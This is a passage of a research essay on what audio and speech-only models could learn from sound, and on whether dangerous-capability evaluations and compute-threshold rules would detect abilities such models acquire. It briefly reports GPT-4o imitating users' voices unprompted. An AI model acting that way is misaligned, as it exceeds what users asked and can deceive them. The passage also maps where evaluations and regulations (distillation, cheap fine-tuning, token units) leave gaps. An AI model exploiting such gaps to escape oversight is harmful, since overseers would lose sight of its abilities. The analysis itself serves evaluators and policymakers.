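The same formula can be used to calculate the glass's dimensions from the sound. The wavelength λ = c/f equals 4(l + 0.62R), and l is zero when the glass is full, so the final wavelength gives the radius. The difference between the first and last wavelengths, divided by four, gives the height. The sound can therefore be used to work out the glass's size in centimetres, which video alone does not provide, because a small glass near the camera looks like a large one further away.

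To test this on real recordings, Bagad and colleagues filmed 805 pours into 50 containers and adapted wav2vec 2.0 to detect the pitch. The network trained on 10,000 simulated pours and then on 195 real ones, with a video network supplying the water level. From sound alone, it estimated the length of the air column to within 0.60 centimetres for containers used in training and 0.71 for new ones. The best off-the-shelf pitch detector was wrong by more than 7 centimetres. The network estimated the containers' radius less accurately, with an average error of at least 1.4 centimetres when the average radius was 3.1.

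A simple classifier also identified containers as cylinders, cones or bottles from the network's vectors with 91% accuracy, although the network was trained only to detect pitch. That score may be inflated because the researchers split the recordings at random, so the classifier had probably trained on other recordings of most of the test containers.

The experiment shows that the sound contains the information, but not that a network would find it by prediction, because the researchers built the formula into the training. There is some reason to expect that it would, since the pitch rises slowly at first and then steeply, and a network could predict this well by tracking the remaining air. But it could do equally well by continuing a familiar curve, without connecting the curve to water, let alone a spill. One test would be to stop a recording halfway and measure the pitch of the network's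 continuation. The pitch follows a different law in bottles than in cylinders, so a network that had memorised only one curve would get the other wrong.

### Materials, distance and rooms

The sound an object makes when struck depends partly on its material. Engineers describe the difference between, say, the ring of glass and the thud of cloth with the quality factor, Q = πf₀/β, where f₀ is the main frequency and β is how quickly the sound dies away. Afolabi, Selyutin and colleagues calculated Q for 17,958 drumstick blows on 17 kinds of material in *How Much Physics Can Vision Learn from Audio?* (2026). Typical values ranged from 15 for cloth to 412 for glass.

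They then tested whether a linear probe could rank the blows by Q from the vectors of existing encoders. The rank correlation with the true order, where 1 is perfect, was 0.73 with the best audio encoder and 0.28 with a single video frame. Naming the material correctly and guessing its typical Q would give 0.43, so the audio vectors contained more information than the material's identity. The correlation was still 0.60 for materials the probe hadn't been trained on.

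This is good evidence that audio encoders represent damping, but both encoders tested had trained on video as well as sound. Afolabi and colleagues also calculated Q from the recordings by fitting a decay curve. A fairly simple calculation on the waveform therefore recovers Q, which weakens the case for calling the encoders' representation of damping a learned world model under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's conditions.

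Distance is more ambiguous, since a distant lorry and a nearby fan can be equally loud at the microphone. *SonicBench* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 audio question-answering systems on 12 physical properties, with two options per question. People averaged 91% and the best model, Qwen3-Omni, averaged 72%, while about half the systems did little better than guessing. No model exceeded 60% on distance. On reverberation, the highest model score was 77%, and people got everything right. Reverberation is the tested property most closely related to room shape, but noticing that a room echoes is much easier than working out where its walls are.

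The systems' encoders often contained more information than the systems could report. Probes on the encoders alone averaged at least 60%, and several did well on reverberation and direction. They did worse on distance, often scoring below 60% when judging a single clip. Each of these scores comes from only 50 test clips, so a score near 60% is hard to distinguish from chance. Most of the encoders had also been trained mainly for speech.

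Training can add some of what is missing. *Teaching Physical Awareness to LLMs through Sounds* (2025) describes a way to simulate how sound travels and pair each recording with written questions and answers. Some of the answers calculate distance from the sound's travel time. But a network that learns by predicting raw audio doesn't get written answers to help it.

### Models of general audio and tests beyond naming

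Encoders for general audio learn much as speech encoders do, but from more varied recordings. They often train on AudioSet, which has about two million YouTube clips. AudioMAE, a masked autoencoder, hides patches of a spectrogram and reconstructs them. BEATs instead predicts a discrete code for each hidden patch, similar to how HuBERT uses clusters.

Newer models change what the network has to predict. *BEST-RQ-2* (Tuncay, Labbé and Pellegrini, 2026) uses a fixed random calculation to produce the codes the network predicts, and divides the work between an encoder and a small predictor, as in Audio-JEPA. This improved overall results across speech, music and everyday sounds. Changing the encoder's architecture made the model slightly worse at speech but better at music and everyday sounds. *AudioMosaic* (2026) trains a network to match two differently masked versions of the same clip.

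*AudioFM* (2026) combines both ideas but, unlike wav2vec 2.0, takes its wrong answers from other recordings. If the hidden patch comes from the kitchen where the milk has boiled over, the hiss of the stove and the echo off the tiles now help to identify it, so training encourages the network to represent them.

Researchers usually evaluate such encoders by adding a classifier to identify the sound, instrument or speaker. The encoders do well on these tests within a single domain, but *Unlocking Strong Supervision* (2026) still describes a single representation for speech, music and everyday sound as an unsolved problem. Identifying sounds is also a weak test of a world model, because the classifier can label a clip "glass breaking" even if the encoder doesn't represent what broke the glass or what will happen next.

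Even reasoning tests often require little more than labels. In *STAR-Bench*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro caption the recordings in two popular benchmarks and then answer the questions from the captions alone. Its scores dropped by only 5.9% and 9.0%. Their own benchmark tests things that are hard to put into words. In one part, a model has to restore the order of three shuffled clips of a single event, such as water coming to the boil, a car passing, or a firework followed by breaking glass. With captions alone, Gemini's scores dropped by 31.5% on these temporal tasks and 35.2% on spatial ones.

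People did much better than all 19 models tested. Part of the problem is that many models are built to average the left and right channels before processing, which removes most clues to direction. When Liu and colleagues put a sound in one channel and its exact inverse in the other, listeners identified it easily, but the models failed because the two channels cancelled out.

Every model in the comparison includes a language model, which may have learned from text that people brush their teeth before they rinse. Researchers could test more directly whether prediction teaches a network how events unfold by using a network trained only on sound. They would play it the clips in the right order and in a wrong one, and check which order it gave the higher probability, as they do with spoken stories.

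### From speech and music to animals

If a network learned general principles from sound, training on one kind of sound should help it with another. The best-known evidence comes from animal recordings. In *NatureLM-audio*, Robinson, Miron and colleagues (2024) connected BEATs to the text model Llama 3.1 and trained the result to answer questions about animal sounds. They tested whether it could tell if a recording contained one zebra finch or several, a task missing from its training. It was right 67.7% of the time when its training had included speech and music, and 50.0% of the time, no better than guessing, when it had not.

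The network's ability to count finches is real transfer, but its training had included counting human speakers and musical instruments, with the correct answers supplied. This result shows that a skill learned from labelled examples can carry over from people to finches, but not that listening to people teaches a network to count.

Text also affected how well the model identified unfamiliar species. Choosing among 200 species left out of its training, it was right 18.1% of the time when it used common names and 34.3% when it used the full classification, from phylum down to species. The recordings were the same, so the structure of the names accounts for the difference. Both scores are far above the 0.5% expected from guessing.

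In October 2026, Plachouras, Robinson and colleagues introduced BEANS-Next, a benchmark that covers much more than naming species, and released ROOTS, a training set of 44 million pairs of audio and text (*BEANS-Next and ROOTS*). The table shows one task from each of the benchmark's four areas. The last column gives results for NatureLM-audio after further training on ROOTS, with a separate model for each area.

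| Task | Qwen3-Omni | NatureLM-audio 1.1 | After ROOTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a call to its description | 43.6% | 28.7% | 97.9% |
| Detect whether a bird is present | 68.4% | 54.7% | 91.5% |
| Pick the species that called first | 36.1% | 29.2% | 47.2% |
| Match an unfamiliar species to recorded examples | 48.0% | 27.0% | 65.0% |

The model still had difficulty with the order of calls after training aimed at it, and its estimates of how many species were present got slightly worse. Plachouras and colleagues suspect that the architecture represents time too coarsely. The last row is the most interesting for general ability, because Qwen3-Omni, a model not specialized in animal sounds, beat the specialist before the extra training. But the benchmark measures what sound and text can do together, because all of these models contain language models, and Earth Species Project's *Broadening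 Audio-Language Capabilities for Bioacoustics* (2026) explains that a language model also wrote part of the training material.

### Matching sounds to words

Ngo and Kim (2024), in *What Do Language Models Hear?*, asked whether text models and audio models arrange the same objects in similar ways. They took a text model's vector for a phrase such as "the sound of fireworks" and an audio model's vector for a recording of fireworks. A probe then learned two matrices, W₁ and W₂, that map both into a shared space, where it measures

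similarity = cos(W₁ · text vector, W₂ · sound vector)

The probe was trained on 70 kinds of sound and tested on recordings of 30 others. It succeeded if it ranked the right name in its top three out of 144, which would happen by chance 2.08% of the time.

With AudioMAE, an audio model trained without labels, the probe succeeded 6% to 10% of the time, depending on the text model. When Ngo and Kim shuffled the text vectors, the success rate fell to 1% or 2%. PaSST, which was trained on labelled sounds, gave the best result, 25%.

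The text and audio models do represent sounds similarly. Fireworks are close to thunder and gunshots in both models' spaces, so a probe that has learned where those two belong can roughly place fireworks. Female speech and bass guitar, which have obvious neighbours, were among the easiest sounds to place. We would expect this if text and sound both reflect the same world, as Ngo and Kim suggest.

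But the probe failed at least nine times out of ten with the label-free model, and the successes require little understanding. Word2vec and GloVe, old methods that give each word a fixed vector based on the words around it, did about as well as some much larger models. A model can also learn which things resemble each other without learning how they work. For example, it could place fireworks next to gunshots without representing that both involve an explosion. PaSST's higher score is even weaker evidence, because PaSST had been trained with labels for the sounds that were new to the probe. AudioMAE's recordings also contained speech, so even its vectors may partly reflect language.

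Verma and Pilanci (2025) make a bolder claim in the title of their paper, *Large Language Models Implicitly Learn to See and Hear Just By Reading*. They fed patches of sound into the text model GPT-2 and adjusted a small share of its weights, and it classified sounds better than a similar network trained from scratch. This suggests that training on text produces a useful starting point for other data. But the network learned to classify sounds from labelled recordings, so the experiment does not show that it learned to hear just by reading.

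### What video models suggest

Video is the most encouraging precedent for learning about the physical world by prediction. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 an image and a written instruction, then checked whether the video it generated solved a task. Veo 3 had not been trained specifically for the tasks, which included outlining objects, simulating buoyancy and moving a circle through a maze. Given ten attempts, it solved 78% of small mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released months earlier.

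Newer video models can also learn from examples. *Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer et al., 2026) tested Gemini Omni 1.1 on an invented rule for scrambling an image's colours. The model could not follow the rule from a full description in the prompt, but adding one example reduced its error in 31 of 32 prompt layouts. Improvements on mazes and other reasoning tasks were less consistent, and specialised models remain better at most of the vision tasks.

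It is unclear how much of this comes from text. Veo 3 follows written instructions, so its training must have connected video with language, and a language model rewrites each prompt before the video model receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues think the rewriter probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. But they also found that a language model alone could not reliably solve the mazes from the image, so the video model contributed something. The colour experiment also suggests this, since the words were present throughout and the example changed the result. Hochlehnert and colleagues leave open whether a model trained only on video could do the same.

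A video model trained without text would still have advantages over an audio model. Every frame shows where things are in relation to each other. In a recording, the sounds from all sources add up to a single changing pressure, or two in stereo, and the network has to separate them before it can locate anything. Objects also stay visible when nothing happens to them. A video model lowers its loss by remembering a cup on a table because the cup appears in frame after frame. The cup makes no sound until someone puts it down or knocks it over, so remembering it in between does little to lower an audio model's loss.

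### A narrow model, unless people talk about what they hear

On this evidence, sound alone would probably teach a network a narrow physical model of how things ring, scrape, flow and break, and to some extent of their size, stiffness and timing. On these subjects the model could be more precise than text, as the filling glass example shows. It would be poor at locating things and would include almost nothing about colour, written signs or anything that stays quiet. Much of the evidence comes from networks that also had help from labels, video or language, so even this narrow model is a reasonable expectation, not yet a demonstrated result.

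Recordings that combine events with talk about them may offer the best chance of learning a broader model. When a woman in a kitchen calls out that the milk has boiled over, the recording captures the hiss and the word "milk" within seconds of each other. A network that predicted both could use each to anticipate the other, connecting what people say with what is happening around them. Audiobooks contain almost no such moments, and a pipeline that keeps only clean speech removes them.

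## Whether capability evaluations would notice

Before releasing their largest models, developers test them for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm. Most of these tests consist of written questions, programming problems or tasks that require software tools. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives typical examples. To test for hacking, OpenAI gave the model 172 challenges and a set of hacking tools, with ten attempts at each challenge. To test for help with biological weapons, it compared how well people answered relevant questions with the model and with only the internet. To test for autonomy, it gave the model tasks such as setting up another language model on a cloud account. The research group Apollo also tested GPT-4o with written questions from the UK's AI safety institute about what the characters in short scenarios believe.

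Later tests cover more dangers but are still mostly written. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists ten kinds of test for biological and chemical weapons alone for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, including virology questions and attempts to get around the screening of DNA orders. It describes none of the ten as spoken. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) covers weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. Such tests usually start from a known threat. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, for instance, describes looking for scenarios in which the model could give an attacker meaningful help. This is a sensible way to limit harm, but it is not a general search for knowledge that nobody expected a model to have.

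### What developers test in audio

GPT-4o could listen and speak as well as read and write, so OpenAI needed spoken tests. It made them by running existing written tests through a speech synthesiser, and usually scored only the text of the model's reply. OpenAI used these tests to measure general knowledge and common sense across a range of voices, and to check whether the model still refused forbidden requests. The model refused almost as reliably in audio as in text.

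OpenAI acknowledged the method's limits. It left out questions containing code or equations because a synthesiser cannot sensibly read them aloud. Synthetic speech also lacks the background noise, interruptions and varied intonation of real conversations, and a transcript of the reply leaves out anything unusual about its sound.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o for dangerous capabilities in text, except for persuasion, which it tested in both text and audio. In a study with more than 3,800 participants, the model's audio clips shifted political opinions 78% as much as clips recorded by people, and its spoken conversations 65% as much as conversations with people. OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness as a low risk in voice and a medium risk in text. Listening to the model also revealed that, on rare occasions, it imitated the user's voice without being asked, which no written test could have found.

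Developers still rely on text models to judge the dangers of voice models. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes GPT-Live-1, which listens and speaks at the same time. OpenAI tested how it handled forbidden content, using real user recordings and synthetic speech, and had people try childlike voices, impersonation and scams. The card contains no scores for biological weapons or hacking. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model could not plausibly pose a high risk in these areas on its own. OpenAI skipped its tests for AI self-improvement because GPT-Live-1 was less capable than the text model GPT-5.5 Thinking on several measures of intelligence. GPT-Live-1 can also pass difficult work to a stronger model, which has its own safeguards.

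Google DeepMind reasons similarly in *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026). It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, its most generally capable models at the time, for severe risks. It then concluded that the audio models added no meaningful new abilities relevant to those risks.

Testing a stronger related model instead of the voice model is a reasonable shortcut when the stronger model has all the voice model's knowledge. GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices shows that a voice model can have skills with sound that the stronger model lacks. A model that learned everything from recordings might have no stronger related model to test.

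### What a miss would require

Capability evaluations would miss a broad ability in an audio model only if four conditions held: the model had the ability, the ability was weaker or absent when the model worked in text, the usual tests could not draw it out, and nobody had another reason to look for it.

The most likely candidate is a speech-only base model, such as a much larger successor to GSLM2, that has learned to continue recordings but has not been trained to follow instructions. It could not read a prompt, and it would not treat a spoken question as a request.

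The least certain condition is that the model has the ability at all. Speech-only models have learned words and grammar, but nobody has shown that one knows many facts. Several of the abilities that worry developers also depend on things people rarely say aloud. OpenAI left code and equations out of its spoken tests, and they are rare in recordings for much the same reason, so a speech-only model is unlikely to learn hacking. It is more likely to learn persuasion, because recordings are full of people selling, flattering, arguing and lying.

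A speech-only model can't take in written words, so a written test would produce no score. A careful evaluator would notice this, but someone else might treat the missing score as a zero. By the reasoning OpenAI applied to GPT-Live-1, a model that does badly on intelligence tests doesn't need to be tested for self-improvement. Applying that reasoning to a speech-only model would mistake being unable to take the test for lacking the ability it measures.

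Standard tests could fail to draw out an audio model's abilities even if the questions were read aloud. Given a recording of a quizmaster asking for the capital of Norway, the model may continue with the quizmaster's next question. The evaluator would mark this as wrong even if the model represented Oslo as the answer. Text base models behave in much the same way, and evaluators have learned to work around it with examples and extra training. OpenAI used custom training in some of its dangerous-capability tests of GPT-4o. Evaluators could adapt tests of audio models in the same ways.

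The least likely possibility is that nobody would have another reason to examine the model. A company that had paid for it would probably want to sell a voice assistant, and training the model to hold a conversation would also make it possible to test. Speech researchers would run the sWUGGY, sBLIMP and Story Cloze benchmarks, though these would reveal little about whether the model had dangerous knowledge.

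Evaluations are therefore most likely to miss an ability in a research model that its developer releases before anyone has turned it into an assistant. GSLM2 nearly fits this description, but nobody has shown that it has a broad ability. Releasing the weights lets outsiders examine a model, but it also lets them train it further, and they could uncover an ability months after the developer had concluded that the model lacked it.

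### What spoken benchmarks measure

Evaluators can choose from many benchmarks that test reasoning in speech. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists 15, on subjects including mathematics, conversation, tool use and the interpretation of everyday sounds, but none is specifically about dangerous capabilities.

Guo and colleagues found that research on spoken reasoning relies mostly on text benchmarks converted to synthetic speech, because so little reasoning material exists as natural speech. One common source is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Commercial developers do this too. For its *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Model Evaluation* (2026), Google used synthetic speech to rerun a written test of whether a model calls software functions correctly.

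Spoken versions of written benchmarks such as GSM8K are useful for measuring how much of its ability a text model keeps when people talk to it, but they are a poor way to discover what a network has learned from recordings, because their questions cover what people thought to ask in writing. For example, they would not show whether a speech-only model had learned how con artists pace their sentences.

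Some audio benchmarks barely require listening. Guo and colleagues cite work showing that models can answer a substantial share of audio questions from the text alone. The team behind the AudioMCQ dataset replaced each recording with 30 seconds of silence to find which questions depend on sound.

Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Text All You Need?*, ran a similar check on their own model, which connects Whisper's encoder to the text model Qwen2.5. They gave it 1,000 two-choice reasoning questions, each as both speech and text, and it scored 57.9%. When they replaced the speech with noise or silence, it still scored about 55%. Always choosing the most common answer in each category would have scored 53.7%. Removing the speech clearly lowered the model's score only on questions about the order of adjectives.

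The format of the answers distorted another comparison. On a larger set of spoken questions, a version of the model trained only on reasoning scored 28.6%, against 43.5% for a version that had also learned to transcribe speech and recognise emotion. But the grading program could find no answer in a fifth of the weaker version's replies, often because an explanation ran past the length limit. Among replies with a readable answer, the scores were 36.1% and 43.9%, so about half of the apparent difference in reasoning came from formatting. Hsu and colleagues tested only one combination of encoder and text model, but evaluators could run the same checks on any system. Without them, a spoken reasoning score may mainly reflect whether a model can make out the question and finish its answer within the length limit.

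### Voice systems are usually weaker than text models

Text tests usually overstate what today's voice systems can do, which is the best reply to the worry about missed abilities. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned 2,931 questions from five text benchmarks into speech and tested 12 voice systems on them. The table compares OpenAI's text model GPT-5 with its voice model GPT-realtime on two kinds of question. The last row compares the average for the best text models with the average for voice systems across all five benchmarks.

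| Questions | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 74.8% | 6.1% |
| Facts | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Average of five benchmarks | 54.0% | 11.3% |

Lin and colleagues suggest that a voice system reasons badly because it has to start talking almost at once and cannot take back what it has said. A text model can try several approaches before it answers. They stress that the experiment cannot isolate the effect of speech, because the text and voice systems are different models with different training.

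More recent results show that a system's score can depend heavily on how long it reasons before answering. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a May 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports results on Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning questions. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 scored 96.6% at high reasoning effort but 71.8% at minimal effort. It took 2.33 seconds to produce its first sound at high effort and 1.12 seconds at minimal effort. According to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API*, the default effort is low, so an ordinary conversation may not show what the model can do, and an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities should use the highest setting.

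Voice agents also trail text models on practical tasks. *τ-Voice* (2026) tests whether voice agents can complete customer-service jobs in areas such as retail and telecommunications. With clear audio, the best provider's agent completed 51% of the jobs, close to the 54% that GPT-4.1 completed in text without extended reasoning. With background noise, varied accents and natural turn-taking, the best score fell to 38%. Under those conditions, the voice agents scored only 30% to 45% as high as GPT-5 did in text with extended reasoning. For most providers, though, most of the gap to GPT-5 was already present with clear audio.

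The gap may have narrowed since these tests. *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe* (Fortin and Schaeff, September 2026) presents a newer Google voice model that also comes in a version with extended thinking. Voice systems could also close the gap by delegating. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, developers can have GPT-Live-1 hand deeper reasoning to the models they pair it with. The user then gets the text model's reasoning through a voice.

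In either case, testing the text model is a cautious way to assess the reasoning of a voice system that draws on it. The test may overestimate the danger, which is safer than underestimating it. This argument doesn't apply to abilities that depend on sound, such as imitating a voice, or to speech-only models, which don't draw on a text model.

### Tests that work without text

Evaluators could test a speech-only model by comparing probabilities, as researchers already do with invented words and story endings. They would record a question and several possible answers in the same voice, and check which answer the model finds most likely. The raw probabilities can mislead, because long or unusual answers tend to get low ones whatever the question. A partial correction is to subtract how likely the model finds each answer a when it has not heard the question q:

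score(a) = log P(a | q) − log P(a)

On 1,000 independent questions, each with two equally plausible answers, a model that guesses would score 50% on average, with a standard error of 1.6 points. Even a score of 55% would be good evidence that the model knew something, so the method is well suited to detecting faint knowledge. However, recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one, and much easier than carrying out a long plan. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities.

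Another option is a spoken few-shot prompt. The evaluator plays a recording in which one person asks several questions and another answers them, and stops it after a new question, so that the most natural continuation is an answer. This would keep the model from asking another question, as a quizmaster might, if the examples fit into its context window. The factual questions that Lin and colleagues recorded last 7.8 seconds on average, so an 82-second window would hold about nine with one-second answers. Their graduate-level science questions last 40 seconds, so the same window would barely hold two. A speech-only model might therefore fail on science because it had heard too few examples to recognise the task.

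Probes don't require the model to answer a question, so an evaluator could use them to check whether it keeps track of a changing situation. When Hsu and colleagues probed their model for emotion, they used different speakers in the training and test recordings so that the probe couldn't rely on familiar voices. Even with such precautions, a probe can only find facts that the evaluator has thought to label. An evaluator can easily label whether a floor is clean at a given point in a recording, but not whether the model could talk a stranger out of their savings, because that isn't a fact about any one recording.

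The most powerful method would be to train the model briefly to answer in text, so that evaluators could use their existing tests. A strict answer format can hide much of a model's ability. Before Hsu and colleagues adapted Qwen2.5 to speech, it scored 8% on written GSM8K problems when the grader required a specific format, and 69% when the grader accepted any clear answer. After training that included the required format, it scored 69% under both grading rules. An evaluator who had used only the strict grading would have mistaken learning the format for a large improvement in mathematics.

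With a speech-only model, evaluators would find it harder to tell whether the training had revealed an ability or added one. Connecting the model to an existing text model would bring in that model's knowledge, so the result would not show what the speech model itself had learned. Even a newly added text output would have to learn words, and the model could pick up facts from the same training examples. Training can also damage abilities. Hsu and colleagues' model became worse at following written instructions, and its score on one test fell from 71% to 59%.

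Evaluators could help separate these effects by giving the same training to a network with random weights and to an early checkpoint of the speech model. They should also keep whole subjects out of the training examples. If training on a few hundred questions about cooking and sport enabled only the finished speech model to answer questions about medicine, its medical knowledge must have come from the recordings. If the network with random weights did equally well, the training or the test would explain the result. Evaluators could avoid text entirely by training the models to answer aloud, but they would still need the same controls.

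The distinction between revealing and adding an ability is essential for deciding whether a world model emerged from sound, but it matters less for deciding whether to release the weights. If a day of training with little compute makes a model good at deceiving people, anyone who downloads it can do that training. The release decision should depend more on whether the same effort would achieve as much with a text model that is already public.

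## Whether rules based on training compute would notice

Several laws use the number of operations used in training to decide which models need scrutiny. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, when there is no model to test. The number also doesn't depend on whether the model is trained on text or audio, so a compute threshold could in principle identify a speech-only model that written tests would miss. But most of these laws also set conditions on the kind of model, and audio models don't always clearly meet them.

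### What the rules count

The first step under the EU's AI Act is to determine whether a model is "general-purpose", meaning that it shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act sets no compute threshold for this, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOPs and it can generate language, "whether in the form of text or audio", or turn text into images or video. Audio includes speech, according to a footnote, so a model trained only on speech can meet the language condition. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

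An earlier draft would have left such a model out. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, the draft would have set a threshold of about 10²² FLOPs and required that a model be able to generate text or images. The European Commission now argues that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, whether they produce it as text or as speech. This argument resembles the case for textless NLP, though nobody has yet shown that a speech-only model can store much knowledge or reason.

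The second step concerns systemic risk. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities of the most advanced models if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. This threshold does not depend on modality, but it applies only to models that already count as general-purpose.

The 10²⁵ threshold matters more for discovering unexpected abilities. Providers of ordinary general-purpose models must write technical documentation, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Only providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave both thresholds in April 2026, and it states that the Commission enforces these duties with fines from 2 August 2026.

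American rules have used a higher threshold. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's legislature used the same figure in the RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had also required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

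| Rule | Operations | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | 10²³ | generates language as text or audio, or images or video from text |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | is a general-purpose model |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | has broad training data, a design meant for general output, and many possible uses |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10²⁶ | cost more than $100 million in computing |
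| US executive order of 2023, revoked | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological sequences | is a broadly applicable model |

None of the American rules excludes audio, but SB 53 covers only models that a developer *designed* for general output. If a company trained a network to continue phone calls and it unexpectedly acquired broad knowledge, the company could argue that it had designed a narrow product. That argument wouldn't work under the EU definition, which depends on what a model can do.

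The revoked order is a precedent for giving one kind of data its own threshold. Its threshold for biological sequence data was a thousand times lower than the general one, because even a small model trained on that data might be dangerous. The same reasoning might support a lower threshold for a specific skill such as imitating voices, which models learn with relatively little compute. It would not support one for speech in general, since speech models need more compute than text models to learn the same things.

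### Where known audio models fall

Few developers publish the training compute of their audio models, so most of the figures below are rough estimates. The estimates count six operations per parameter for each training token, a rule the European Commission also suggests for large transformers.

| Model | Parameters | Training FLOPs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuervo and Marxer's best | 823 million | 4 × 10²⁰ | calculated from published figures |
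| SODA | 4 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | published |
| GSLM2 | 6.5 billion | 2 to 4 × 10²² | rough estimate |
| MiMo-Audio | 7 billion | about 3 × 10²³, without starting weights | rough estimate |
| Apple's diffusion model | 16 billion | 10²³ to 2 × 10²⁴ | rough estimate |

The GSLM2 estimate assumes one pass through six million hours of speech at 25 to 50 steps a second. For MiMo-Audio, 100 million hours at 6.25 steps a second is 2.3 trillion steps, and adding the 3.8 trillion text tokens brings the total to about 6 trillion. At six floating-point operations per parameter for each step or token, training the 7 billion parameters takes 2.5 × 10²³ operations.

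Estimating the training compute of Apple's model takes more guesswork. Ramapuram and colleagues trained it on "tens of millions of hours", with five minutes of context for each minute it had to generate. They compressed the context into 4,096 vectors, and the generated minute has 4,800 frames. If they had 30 million hours and cut them into six-minute pieces, one pass would take about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOPs. Using every minute once as the part to generate would take about six times as many FLOPs. But the context and the continuation pass through partly separate sets of weights, which could halve the total.

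By these estimates, the two largest models exceed the EU's lower limit, and none reaches the higher one unless starting weights add far more compute than expected. Even the highest estimate for Apple's model is about a sixth of 10²⁵. GSLM2, the only large speech-only model in the table, falls below both limits. SODA does too, although it would have exceeded the draft limit of 10²². The European Commission says it raised the draft limit because the examples below 10²³ were research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not consider representative of the models the Act should cover. Much of the work on speech-only models has come from universities, so this change leaves out many of the models in which someone might first see a new ability.

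Exceeding 10²³ FLOPs doesn't necessarily make a model general-purpose either. One of the Commission's examples is a sound-effects generator trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs that can speak but cannot stay consistent over a brief conversation. The Commission would not count it as general-purpose if it could do nothing else well. Apple's model might not count for the same reason, since it speaks fluently but loses coherence.

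### What goes into the count

Most capable speech models start from a text model. When developers check a model against the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, the European Commission wants them to include the compute used to train any weights the model started from. For the largest SIMS model, including the text model's training compute multiplies the total by about 1,200.

According to the European Commission, however, someone who modifies another company's model becomes responsible as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then has to document only the changes. The SIMS researchers used less than a thousandth of the original compute. If a model gained a risky skill with voices this way, the original developer would not have tested for it, and these rules would not require the team that added the skill to test for it either.

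Distillation leaves another gap because the Commission does not require developers to count the compute used to train a "parent" model whose outputs a new model learns from. A speech model could start from random weights, learn to match a text model's predictions, and acquire much of that model's knowledge, while the official total covered only its own training. The exclusion also applies to text models, but it matters more for speech because copying from text models seems to be the most efficient way to give a speech model knowledge.

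### Whether a capable speech-only model would cross a limit early

The strongest reason to trust compute thresholds is that learning from speech has taken so much compute. Even after correcting for guessing, Cuervo and Marxer's results imply that a speech-only model would need at least 2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to match the text model Pythia 6.9B on grammar or common sense. Training Pythia took 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs, which is below the EU's lower threshold. If these projections held, the rules would cover a speech-only model but not a text model of the same ability.

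But GSLM2 shows that this margin could shrink quickly. It used an estimated 2 to 4 × 10²² FLOPs to close much of the gap with text models on words and grammar. The new representation or modelling method that Ramapuram and colleagues call for might also make speech-only models more capable and greatly reduce the compute needed to train them.

The choice of units directly affects the count. A 7-billion-parameter model reaches 10²³ FLOPs after training on 2.4 trillion items, and the next table shows how many hours of speech that represents for different units.

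| Representation | Items per hour | Hours before reaching 10²³ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| SODA's codec tokens | 360,000 | 6.6 million |
| HuBERT units, repeats merged | 68,000 | 35 million |
| Syllable-like units | 18,000 | 130 million |
| Text transcripts | 14,400 | 165 million |

With syllable-like units, the model could train on 20 times as much speech as with SODA's tokens and stay below the limit. A developer with 100 million hours of speech could use all of it. If a model learned as much from each hour in either form, a threshold set in operations would cover the version trained on SODA's tokens but not the one trained on syllable-like units.

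Even then, speech would be no harder to regulate than text. As the units become more efficient, the compute needed to train on an hour of speech approaches the compute needed to train on its transcript. A speech-only model could stay below a compute threshold that an equally capable text model exceeds only if it learned more per operation than the text model. Nothing suggests that it would for facts or reasoning. It may for skills that text barely teaches, such as using tone of voice to win someone's trust.

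### Models of other sounds

Suppose a company used 10²⁴ FLOPs to train a network on engine noise, weather, footsteps and animal calls, with every human voice removed. Unlike a speech model, the network could not generate language, so it would not meet the EU's numerical criterion. The closest of the European Commission's examples is a model of weather or other physical systems, which the Commission treats as out of scope if it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

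Under the guidelines, a model that fails the criterion still counts as general-purpose if it shows significant generality, so an unexpectedly broad model of sound would be legally covered. But someone would first have to discover that the model was general, and the Commission introduced the criterion so that companies would have something simple to check.

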